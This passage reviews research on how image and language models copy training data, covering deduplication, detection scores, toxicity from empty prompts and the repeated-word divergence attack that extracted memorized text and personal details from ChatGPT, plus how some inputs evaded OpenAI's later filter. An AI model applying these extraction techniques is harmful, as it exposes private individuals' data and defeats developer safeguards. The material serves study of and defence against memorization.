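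Both studies link copying to duplication. Somepalli and colleagues found that the training images behind their closest matches occurred 34.1 times on average, against 11.6 times for a random image. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted occurred at least 100 times, but they had deliberately looked for duplicated images. Imagen, a larger Google model, was more prone to copying than Stable Diffusion. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried and 3 of 500 unusual images that occurred only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 unusual images. Duplication therefore makes copying much more likely, but a model with enough capacity can also copy images that occur only once.

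Captions also affect how much a model copies. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, retrained a version of Stable Diffusion on a small image set with different kinds of caption. Copying was lowest when every image had the same caption and highest when each had its own detailed caption. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model's memory. When they duplicated images but gave each duplicate a different caption, copying no longer rose with the number of duplicates.

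A prompt with no subject supplies no such key, so it should be a poor way to get a copy out of a large image generator. Small models, however, can copy training images even when trained without captions. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 such models on CIFAR-10, a research set of 50,000 thumbnails. The models generated about a million pictures, which included copies of 1,280 training images. In the 2022 experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, copying by captionless models faded as the training set grew to about 30,000 images.

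*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or several models trained on different parts of it. The 109 copies therefore show what a well-informed attacker could find in Stable Diffusion, but they don't measure how often an empty prompt would produce one.

### How investigators confirm a copy

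Searching the training data is the most direct test for copied text, but the result depends on where one looks. When Carlini and colleagues prompted a model with passages that occurred 100 times in the training data, 15.8% of the outputs matched the original continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the data. An exact search also misses copies with small changes. Lemley and Cooper describe an almost complete copy of the first Harry Potter book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that differed from the reference text mainly in formatting and American spellings. Each difference would break an exact match. For a closed model, investigators have to search other collections of web text. A long match there is strong evidence of copying, but failing to find one proves little.

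For images, researchers measure the distance between a generated image and the nearest training image. Nasr and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, averaged the squared differences, and took the square root. They counted a result below 0.15 as a copy. Pixel distance misses copies that the model has shifted or cropped, and it produces false matches on small images because unrelated pictures of blue sky, for example, have similar pixel values. For CIFAR-10, the team therefore checked whether the nearest training image was unusually close compared with the next fifty. Copy-detection networks can recognize a single copied object, but they sometimes give high scores to unrelated pictures with plain textures.

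When there is no corpus to search, the model's own probabilities can suggest which outputs to investigate. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model, and a memorized text has a low value. So does a text that merely repeats one phrase. The researchers who attacked GPT-2 corrected for this with zlib, a common file-compression program, and ranked each text *x* by

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\log \text{perplexity}(x)}{\text{zlib entropy}(x)}$$

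where the zlib entropy is the size of the compressed text in bits. A repeated phrase compresses to almost nothing, so the small denominator raises its score. A low score picks out text that the model finds predictable and zlib does not, such as a memorized string of random characters.

The ratio can't confirm that a passage was copied, because a model also assigns high probability to famous quotations and standard legal wording after training on many versions of them. It can also miss a short memorized string inside a long original passage, since the score averages over the whole text. It also requires token probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide.

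### Copying in ordinary use

Most of these experiments were designed to provoke copying. To measure it in ordinary use, Somepalli and colleagues (in the 2023 study) ran 100,000 prompts from real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1. About 1.2% of the resulting images scored above 0.5 for similarity to a training image. Some of these were false matches with plain textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the dataset, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

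For text, in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Michael Aerni and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots harmless tasks such as writing a letter or a tutorial. They measured the share of each answer made up of passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. For some models the share was as high as 15%, far more than in human writing on the same tasks. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so much of the overlap is stock phrasing, but a few answers consisted entirely of text found online. Asking the models to be original reduced the average overlap but didn't eliminate the worst cases.

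### What deduplication removes

Deduplication means deleting repeated items before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, tested it on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times. C4 has about 360 million documents, so if none contained the sentence twice, a model that fit C4 perfectly would produce it in about one of every 5,900 outputs from an empty prompt.

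Lee and colleagues used two methods. The exact method sorts every possible ending of the entire dataset alphabetically, which puts identical passages next to each other, and then deletes repeats of 50 tokens or more. In C4, 7.18% of all tokens belonged to such repeats. The second method looks for pages that differ in a few words, such as flight advertisements that change only the cities and dates. It compares the sets of five-word sequences in two documents, using a small sample of each set to save time. If *s* is the number of sequences that two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either, their settings select the pair for a closer check with probability

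$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

This gives over 99% for *s* = 0.8, about 30% for 0.7 and under 2% for 0.6. A moderately edited copy will therefore usually remain after deduplication.

When a model trained on the original C4 generated text without a prompt, over 1% of its tokens belonged to passages copied from the training data. Deduplicating the data reduced this share about tenfold without making the model worse at predicting new text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, help explain why the effect is so large. They found that doubling the number of copies of a passage more than doubles the rate at which models regenerate it, and that models hardly ever regenerate passages with only one copy. In a related result, Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found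 that short continuations from three open model families varied less than the training text did, so models may overproduce what is already common.

Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on the original and deduplicated versions of C4. Deduplication cut copying from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times, but made no difference for passages that had occurred more than about 100 times. They suspect that the filter missed near-copies of the most widespread text. *Beyond the Black Box* describes research in which models memorized a passage by combining several overlapping versions of it. A model could therefore still memorize a chain letter that changes slightly each time somebody forwards it, even after deduplication.

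Near-duplicates are an even greater problem with images, because every resized or recompressed copy is a different file. According to Nasr and colleagues, the makers of many image datasets remove an entry only if its web address and caption both match another entry's. When the team used a similarity measure to remove 5,275 images from CIFAR-10 and trained a new model, the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect in web-scale models, where copying follows duplication more closely. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on deduplicated data, partly fits that expectation. It no longer copied the large clusters of duplicates that Somepalli and colleagues tested, but it did produce the possible copies from real users' prompts.

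### Training methods that discourage copying

Developers can also change how a model learns from the copies that remain. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans et al., 2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which leaves a fixed fraction of tokens, such as one in four, out of the training loss. The model reads these tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them in that passage. To reproduce the passage later, it has to guess each of these tokens, and one wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original. A 50-token suffix has about twelve such tokens, and a model that guessed each correctly 80% of the time would get all twelve right about 7% of the time.

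The goldfish loss uses the preceding words to determine which tokens to skip, so identical copies have identical gaps. If the choice were random, a second copy would fill in what the first had left out. In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. It memorized 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. Near-duplicates are again the weak point, because different wording just before a gap can move the gap.

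Xu and colleagues suggest placing sensitive passages deeper in the training sequence, away from the opening tokens that serve as a cue. This greatly reduced copying without hurting general performance. However, developers would have to know which passages are sensitive, and they could delete any they knew to be illegal or vile.

For image models, *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) tested more general captions, which are less likely to retrieve a specific training image. These lowered a replication score from 0.662 to 0.449 with almost no change in image quality, and a second technique brought it down to 0.374. Differentially private training is stricter. It limits how much any single item can affect the model and adds noise to hide the remaining effect. Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, but training failed every time. It would also give little protection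 to heavily repeated items, since the limit applies to each copy separately.

### Which harmful items a model is likely to copy

Models are most likely to output copies of harmful items that circulate widely, such as spam templates, chain messages and notorious images. Spam may be the most likely of these to be copied. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was machine-generated, with only names, products or dates changed, and filters tend to miss this kind of repetition.

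The known abuse images in LAION-5B look less likely than heavily duplicated images to be reproduced exactly. In the one segment with published figures, none of the distinct images appeared more than eight times, whereas most of the copies extracted from Stable Diffusion came from images that appeared at least 100 times. This is only weak reassurance, because the segment is a small part of the dataset, the search could have missed altered copies, and Imagen reproduced images that appeared only once in its training set. Testing this directly would mean trying to generate illegal images.

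Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of every harmful item, and it can raise or lower the harmful share of the data. Suppose that 2% of documents are harmful, and that each harmful text occurs five times on average and each harmless one three times. After deduplication, the harmful share falls to about 1.2%. If the copy counts were swapped, it would rise to about 3.3%. A forum full of original abuse would make up a larger share of the data after deduplication, because little of it would be removed compared with the text around it.

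Removing duplicates also doesn't prevent a model from generating new material of the same kind. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognizable portrait that wasn't close to any training image. The model had learned the face from many different photographs, and removing duplicates would have left them all in the training set.

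## Empty and near-empty text prompts

A language model needs at least one token to start from, so even an "empty" prompt contains one. Developers put a special marker between documents in the training data, and anyone who wants unprompted text gives the model only this marker. In training, the marker comes before documents as different as soup recipes, court rulings and pornographic stories, so it indicates that a new document is starting but not what the document is about.

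### From the start marker to a finished text

Given an empty prompt, a base model follows the statistics of its training data one token at a time. Suppose that 2% of the documents begin with "Hot" and that 10% of those continue with "singles". A model that had fitted its data perfectly would write "Hot" first in 2% of runs and follow it with "singles" in 10% of those, so the two words would open 0.2% of its outputs, the same share as in the training documents. Each later token depends on the ones before it in the same way. The model would therefore produce spam, pornography and recipes in the same proportions as its training data.

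Most software changes these proportions, because it adjusts the probabilities before drawing each token. One setting, the temperature *T*, turns each probability *pᵢ* into

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower one favors tokens that were already likely. If a harmless word has a 98% chance and a harmful one 2%, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the harmful word's chance to 0.4%, and a temperature of 1.3 raises it to 4.8%. The software applies the temperature at every token, so the shifts add up over a text.

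Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*, discards the rest and scales up what remains. With *p* at 0.9, it discards up to a tenth of the probability at each step. If it always discarded the full tenth, a 20-token text drawn by plain sampling would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of containing only tokens that top-p would keep. The actual chance is higher because many tokens are easy to predict, but top-p is most likely to exclude texts with rare wording.

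Harmful words tend to be rare. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 5,000 prompts for short stories and scored the results with the Perspective API, a widely used detector that defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Raising *p* in top-p sampling made no difference to the average score until *p* reached 0.9, so most of the toxic words lay in the last tenth of the probability. With prompts that were already toxic, the pattern reversed, because toxic words were then among the most likely continuations. Top-p sampling therefore makes a model look less toxic on an empty prompt than on an abusive one.

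### Toxic text from models with no prompt

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured toxicity in both the unprompted output of early language models and their training text. They gave five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, only a start marker or its nearest equivalent. They generated 10,000 snippets of up to 20 tokens from each model, using nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9, and counted a snippet as toxic if its Perspective score was 0.5 or more. For every model, the most toxic of 100 snippets typically passed that threshold, and for most models the most toxic of 1,000 scored above 0.9.

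The smallest version of GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one snippet that a toxicity detector rated as toxic in 25 tries. If the tries are independent, the chance is about 1.6% per snippet. The same detector rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic. OpenAI had collected those documents by following links from Reddit. It had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities, but at least 63,000 of the documents had also been shared in communities that Reddit banned or quarantined.

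GPT-2's snippets were therefore toxic less than half as often as its training documents. The model may still have learned the toxic part, since top-p sampling had removed the rarest words and a 20-token snippet can end before the first insult in an abusive document. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, reports a similar gap: 0.8% of the training text scored above 0.5 for toxicity, against 0.4% of the model's unprompted samples.

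A further experiment by Gehman and colleagues gives better evidence that the data causes the toxicity. They continued training GPT-2 on selected web pages and repeated the test. The chance of a toxic snippet in 25 tries, originally 33%, was 9% after training on non-toxic pages and 93% after training on toxic ones. The 9% and 93% correspond to about 0.4% and 10% per snippet. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs from the original model's output lowered the chance only to 27%, so most of what the detector flagged didn't depend on those words.

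Some prompts about a particular topic lead to more toxicity than no prompt at all. When the team gave GPT-2 the inoffensive first half of a sentence from the web, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries was 48%. But the team had deliberately included many toxic sentences, and the insult is often in only one half of such a sentence, so some of the inoffensive prompts were the beginnings of toxic sentences.

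Xu, He and colleagues similarly found that GPT-2's stories were more toxic than its training text, with an average toxicity score of about 0.21 in one setting, against 0.133. They suggest that the model gives rare words too much probability. However, fiction may contain more violence and swearing than the average web page, so the result doesn't conflict with Gopher's.

### Verbatim copies from the start marker

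A toxicity score doesn't show whether text is copied or new. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) searched for copied text in the output of the largest GPT-2. They drew 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third started from the marker alone, with each token sampled from the 40 most likely. Another third also started from the marker, but the temperature fell from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, which produced unusual openings before sampling returned to normal. The rest started from five to ten tokens of web text.

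The team could not read so many samples, so it used six measures to rank them by how suspiciously predictable they were and inspected 1,800. Team members searched the web for matches, and OpenAI compared the candidates with the training data. Together they confirmed 604 distinct passages copied from that data. The start marker alone produced 331 of them, 191 with ordinary sampling and 140 with the falling temperature.

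Most of the copies were dull text such as news, error logs, software licenses and lists. But 45 were promotional texts and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One copy held the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in a single training document. The experiment proves that an empty prompt can bring out copies, but it doesn't measure how often they are harmful, because none of the team's 18 categories covered pornography or hate speech.

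A single output can also mix copied text with fabrication. One sample began with the real Instagram biography of a pornography producer, then falsely described an American fashion model as a pornographic actress. A search of the training data would find the biography but no source for the false claim, which is the more harmful of the two.

The 604 copies make up 0.1% of the samples, which Carlini and colleagues call an extremely loose lower bound because they inspected so few of the samples. The samples were also repetitive, with several hundred of the 200,000 drawn from the marker with ordinary sampling reproducing the user guidelines of the same streaming site. Many memorized passages need a more specific prompt. The team could not reliably reproduce any of the copies found with web text by reusing the same short opening, but nearly all came back when it supplied all the text before the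 copied passage.

### What newer models write about

In February 2026, Kwon and Zou published a much broader survey, using aligned models with the chat template removed. They wrote 36 prompts with no topic, six in each of six styles, ranging from bare punctuation to "Shall we explore something?". They drew 16,000 samples from each of 16 models, or 256,000 in total, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per sample, a temperature of 1 and a top-*p* of 0.9. A language model then labeled each sample by subject. On a subset, its labels matched Claude's about 75% of the time.

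The subjects varied widely between model families:

- GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of downloadable models, wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%.
- Llama, from Meta, most often produced literature (9.1%), followed by psychology and philosophy.
- DeepSeek produced religious text in 4.6% of samples, against less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.
- Qwen, from Alibaba, often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

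The pattern held when Kwon and Zou split the prompts in half and compared the halves. They suspect that Qwen produces exam questions because its training used them heavily. Developers scrape much the same web, so differences this large probably come more from how each company selects its data and tunes its models. Kwon and Zou also note that GPT-OSS, which wrote about law in less than 0.2% of samples, isn't necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests. Likewise, a model that seldom writes hateful text unprompted may still be quite able to write it.

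Degenerate text appeared in 1.9% of DeepSeek's outputs and 10.3% of Qwen's. In more than 96% of these cases, the repetition continued to the sample's maximum length. Some of the repeated phrases contained links to personal Facebook, Instagram or Twitter accounts. Kwon and Zou estimate the rate of social media accounts and email addresses at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Many of the links were invalid or invented, but one Llama sample contained Facebook and Instagram links that both worked in January 2026, so it probably contains copied text. The dead links are harder to interpret because some may be copies of links to accounts that their owners have since closed.

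### How later training changes the picture

In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris generated 10 million samples from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller GPT-OSS model, without giving it a prompt. Hardly any resembled web text. The model mostly wrote mathematics and programming problems and tried to solve them, and it produced one problem about dominoes more than 5,000 times. After pretraining, OpenAI had trained the model extensively to reason through such problems, and that training largely determines what the model writes when the prompt is empty. The samples are therefore not evidence that OpenAI's scraped data contained little pornography or hate speech.

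Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, could examine this more directly because OLMo 2's developers had published its training data. They drew 1,000 samples from the tuned model using only the start marker as the prompt, and another 1,000 using the marker and the opening of the chat template. For each sample, they found the closest match in meaning among the 939,000 examples from the first stage of tuning. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 is identical, was 0.857 with the marker alone and 0.892 with the template. Both scores are high, but the team doesn't report how an ordinary web page would score, so it is unclear how much of the 0.857 is due to tuning. The increase to 0.892 shows that adding the template's opening brings the output closer to the tuning data.

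They also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers had tuned by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its practice questions word for word. This surprised the researchers because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to recite questions. The finding suggests one explanation for Morris's domino problem, although nobody outside OpenAI can check whether that problem was in the training data.

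Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, asked how evenly models spread their probabilities when the input means nothing. Prompts included empty strings, random characters and nonsense syllables. For each token position, Hryszko calculated

$$\text{ED} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log V}$$

where *H(p)* is the entropy of the model's probabilities and *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The score is 0 when every token is equally likely and 1 when the model is certain of the next one. Models from three families, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, averaged between 0.295 and 0.300 on meaningless input, and between 0.333 and 0.341 on ordinary text. Removing the meaning from the prompt thus changed little, and the three models behaved almost identically.

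Despite this similarity, the models can write different things, because the score measures how concentrated the probabilities are but not on which words. A model that favors Bible verses can score the same as one that favors Python code. Each score is also an average over about 500 generated tokens, and after the first few the model is mostly continuing its own text. Hryszko points out that software adds a start marker even to an empty string, and that the experiment can't separate the effects of early and late training because all three models were instruction-tuned.

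Hryszko's scores, which can range from 0 to 1, average 0.30 and have a standard deviation of about 0.44 within a text. The highest possible standard deviation for that average is 0.46, so nearly every position must have scored close to 0 or 1. A score near 0 would mean that almost any word in the vocabulary could come next. This is rare in fluent writing, so part of the result may be a measurement error.

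Estimating the unsafe share of a scrape from a model's output requires the base model, sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off. Even then, the estimate would describe the mix of data after the developer had filtered and reweighted it. Many companies never release a base model. An aligned model's response to an empty prompt is a poor measure of the scrape because it also reflects tuning and sampling settings.

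### Finding and counting rare outputs

If one in 1,000 outputs from an empty prompt is harmful, a single try will almost certainly produce nothing harmful, but 1,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and 3,000 tries have a 95% chance. A system that handled a million empty prompts would produce about a thousand harmful outputs.

By the same arithmetic, a tester who sees no harmful output in *n* tries can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 25 clean outputs, the rate could still be as high as 11%, while 16,000 would rule out anything above about one in 5,300. Kwon and Zou therefore collected enough samples from each model to measure quite rare harm. But their main results classify outputs by subject, so a hateful essay about politics would count as politics. They also removed some sensitive words from the data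 they released, so scoring the public version for harm may give too low a figure.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest thing to a harm count for newer models under near-empty input. The team gave two aligned Llama 3 models only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The models invented user requests, which the team then had them answer. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the 4 million pairs of requests and answers as potentially harmful, which could still be tens of thousands of pairs. The template also steered the models towards the kind of request they had seen during tuning, so the result is weak evidence of what they would write without it.

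Other recent toxicity studies use prompts with content. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 responded to toxic prompts with toxic text more than 98% of the time, but that models generally answered non-toxic prompts with non-toxic text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-2 with openings taken from real web text. Neither result can substitute for a toxicity rate on empty prompts, because the prompts in both studies supply a subject and often a tone.

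Screenshots that people post online don't show how often a model produces vile text, because a user who gets 999 ordinary outputs and one vile one will usually post only the vile one. A genuine screenshot proves only that the model can produce such text.

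## One word repeated many times

ChatGPT users can't send the model a truly empty prompt, because the product wraps whatever they type in a chat template. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that asking it to repeat one word forever could still make it write like a base model. ChatGPT repeated the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text, which was usually nonsense but sometimes a passage copied from the web. The researchers call this switch divergence.

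### How much ChatGPT copied

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the team merged four large public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte substitute. It counted a passage as a copy if at least 50 tokens in a row (about 38 words) appeared there word for word. The team chose that length after looking for overlaps with news articles written after the largest collections were complete. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so the team doubled that number.

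The team first gave ChatGPT a few random tokens and let it continue, a method that works well on base models. On this test, ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing, since only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to copied passages. Even a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters had a higher rate, at 0.031%. The rate was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions but not to chat.

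Asking for repetition raised the share of ChatGPT's output that was copied about 150-fold, to roughly 3% of tokens. With $200 worth of queries, the team obtained over 10,000 different copied passages. A later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171. The longest was a website's terms of service, at more than 4,000 characters. Over 93% of the passages appeared only once, so a few widely repeated texts don't account for the total. The true rate was probably higher. When team members searched Google for passages from 494 outputs, they found matches for 150, while the nine-terabyte collection contained matches for only 70.

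The team found memorized personal information in 16.9% of 15,000 outputs. It used software and a language model to pick out possible names, birthdays, addresses, phone numbers and social media accounts, then looked for them in the collection. The details were real in 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain any. In a narrower count in the 2025 version, 9.5% of 15,309 outputs contained phone numbers or email addresses.

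The sources were mostly ordinary web pages. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* lists news sites, blogs, fan wikis and internet comments among them.

### Sexual and violent text, and the choice of word

Among the copied passages, Nasr and colleagues found explicit text, text from dating sites, and text about guns and war. They also ran outputs through the Perspective API toxicity detector, which gave 133 of them a score above 50%. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were scored. If it was the 15,309 they searched for phone numbers, fewer than 1% scored that high. The detector measures rude and abusive language, so it could miss a politely worded advertisement for pornography or an article about weapons.

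This kind of material appeared more often when the repeated word was itself sexual. Similarly, repeating "book" and "poem" led to paragraphs from novels and complete poems, including Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The choice of word therefore still gives the model a hint about the subject, even though hundreds of repeats add nothing to that hint.

Even a single word can strongly indicate what kind of text will follow. Suppose that 2% of training documents are sexual, and that a certain sexual word opens one in 1,000 of those but only one in a million of the others. About 95% of the documents that open with that word are then sexual, so a model that continued from it in proportion to its training data would nearly always write sexual text. A real model may behave differently after hundreds of repeats, because such long runs are rare in training. Nasr and colleagues don't report separate rates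 for sexual and neutral words, so the size of the effect is unknown. But a tester who gets pornography by repeating a sexual word has learned little about how often the model would produce it after a neutral one.

Words also differed in their effects, with no obvious connection to their meaning. The most effective word led ChatGPT to copy training data 164 times as often as the least effective one. Some words made ChatGPT diverge less often, and others caused divergences that contained fewer copies.

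Only words that form a single token worked. The team could study this more closely in the instruct model because OpenAI let users see its token probabilities. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the chance of another repeat fell from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

### Why a long run of one word derails a model

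Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one token works like the start marker, making the model ignore what came before and start a new text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could produce this effect. They studied it mainly in Meta's LLaMA-2.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. In an attention layer, the model computes a weighted average over the current token and the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1, and adds the result to the current token's vector. In many layers, the first token receives a large share of the weight regardless of its meaning, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink seems to absorb weight that isn't needed elsewhere, and models write less fluently without it.

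To create the sink, the model has to distinguish the first token from the rest. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer does this with parallel units called heads. Each head averages over the current token and those before it, and tends to give more weight to the earlier ones. The first token has nothing before it, so its average contains only itself, while a later token in ordinary text gets a mixture. A few "sink neurons" in an early layer respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's vector, and these values cause later layers to give that token heavy attention weights.

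This method fails on a long run of identical tokens, because the average of a thousand identical vectors is the same as any one of them. The repeated tokens therefore get the same mark as a first token, and the sink neurons respond to them too. Later layers then give heavy weight to many tokens in the run, when only the first token should get it. Yona and colleagues conclude that this disrupts normal processing and makes the model diverge.

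In practice, an instruction usually comes before the run. Suppose that it has *k* tokens with vectors *vⱼ*, that *n* copies of a token with vector *v* follow, and that the last copy gives weight *αⱼ* to each instruction token. In the first layer, its average is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j v_j+\Big(1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\Big)v$$

The researchers use an earlier result that no single weight can exceed *e*^δ/*n*, where δ is a constant that depends on the model. The distance between this average and *v* is therefore at most

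$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where *r* is the length of the longest vector involved. This limit shrinks towards zero as the run grows. With ten instruction tokens and equal weights, the instruction makes up about 9% of the average after 100 repeats and 1% after 1,000.

Yona and colleagues extend the argument to all the layers. Their theorem, stated informally, is that as the number of repeats grows without limit, the model's representation of the last repeat becomes indistinguishable from its representation of the word on its own. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this representation, so the instruction gradually loses its influence.

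The theorem also fits two of the findings about ChatGPT. The limit is a text consisting of one word, so a sexual word could still steer the output after the instruction has lost its effect. Repeating a two-token word alternates between two different vectors, whose average matches neither, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

The theorem doesn't specify how many repeats produce a sink in a real model. In the team's tests, sinks appeared after about 450 repeats in a LLaMA-1 model, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in a LLaMA-3 model. Some words created no sink in LLaMA-2 no matter how often the team repeated them, so other factors must also matter. The other models also had sink neurons, but the team observed this way of marking the first token only in LLaMA-2.

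The best evidence for the sink neurons' role comes from switching them off. When the researchers set the neurons' output to zero, the unusually large values shrank in all four models, both for the marker that opens a text and for repeated words. The same neurons therefore help to cause both effects.

The researchers also propose a patch that records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it should be low, and holds the neuron at that level for every later token. The first token then remains the only sink. On five standard tests, the patch changed LLaMA-2's scores by less than one percentage point in either direction. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five, which the researchers consider negligible. They give a few example outputs in which the patch prevents divergence, but don't measure how often it works.

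### Why some of the text is a copy

Attention sinks can explain why a model stops repeating a word, but not why it sometimes goes on to recite a training document, which Yona and colleagues acknowledge is still unclear. In their main example, a Pythia model wrote an explanation of 3D printing after 50 repeats of the word "as". They matched it to a page in the training data that makes similar points in different words. Many web pages explain 3D printing, so the explanation looks more like a new sample from the learned distribution than a copy.

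Divergence usually occurs without copying. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve open models, and all of them diverged. A small OPT model diverged 32% of the time, and a Pythia model of similar size did so 85% of the time. But the largest LLaMA model they tested went on to produce copied text in fewer than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs, and 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were copied from a total of 23 documents.

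In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign that distinguishes verbatim copies from other divergent text. They gave 500 repetition prompts to the largest Llama 2 base model. It diverged on 78% of them, but by their count only 0.2%, or one in 500, yielded a verbatim copy. They then tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many different tokens could plausibly come next. In one example, entropy rose sharply and stayed high for a while before the model recited the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd". Other divergent text showed a smaller or shorter rise, or none. Ko and colleagues consider a sustained rise necessary for copying but not sufficient, though repetition gave them very few copies to test this on.

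One possible explanation is that an uncertain model can start almost any kind of document. If it happens to write the opening of a passage it has memorized well, the rest can follow, because recall is strongest at the start of a document. If so, copies would be common only in a model that had memorized a lot. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data many times, which would have increased memorization, but outsiders can't check this.

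Repetition is a poor way to obtain copies of training text from base models. When Ko and colleagues gave the same Llama 2 model five-token snippets of Wikipedia, 8.6% of prompts produced copies, more than forty times the rate for repetition. In ChatGPT, however, random snippets produced almost no copies and repetition produced thousands. So repetition probably worked on ChatGPT mainly because it stopped the model from answering as an assistant.

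### What alignment had hidden

Nasr and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 longest copies they had already obtained. They gave ChatGPT each one without its last 50 tokens and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% exactly, although it had written all of these passages after a repetition prompt. The instruct model completed 75%.

The two models had therefore memorized many of the same passages, most likely during their shared pretraining. Alignment had made ChatGPT much less likely to recite these passages in response to ordinary requests, but had not removed them from the model.

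The 2025 version of the paper shows that this also applies to toxic text. The researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on a small set of examples so that it would continue a text instead of discussing it. They gave it the openings of highly toxic documents from the Pile, and in about 4% of cases it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The rate may be higher among documents ChatGPT was trained on, since OpenAI may not have used the whole sample. The prompts averaged several hundred tokens, so the result shows what the model had stored but not how often a degenerate prompt would bring it out.

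A developer who tests only the finished chat model can easily miss such material. Nasr and colleagues think it might not have been hard to find in the base model, but OpenAI never released that model.

### OpenAI's response and newer models

The researchers informed OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, according to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, OpenAI had begun to filter prompts containing a single repeated token. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reported that ChatGPT had started flagging requests for endless repetition as a violation of its rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* noted that OpenAI's terms didn't explicitly prohibit such requests.

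Dropbox's security team found that some repeated input still got past the filter and could make both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge, although the original method had not worked on GPT-4. OpenAI then improved the filter and added time limits on its servers, according to a summary of Dropbox's findings in ZenML's *LLM Security* (2024). Such measures block one type of prompt but leave the memorized text in the model. Yona and colleagues have since found inputs that exploit related weaknesses without a repeated word, as have Ko and colleagues.

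Simple repetition now seems to achieve little against aligned models. Ko and colleagues tried 500 repetition prompts on each of three aligned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations and found no copies. With only 500 prompts per model, the true rate for each could still be as high as 0.6%.

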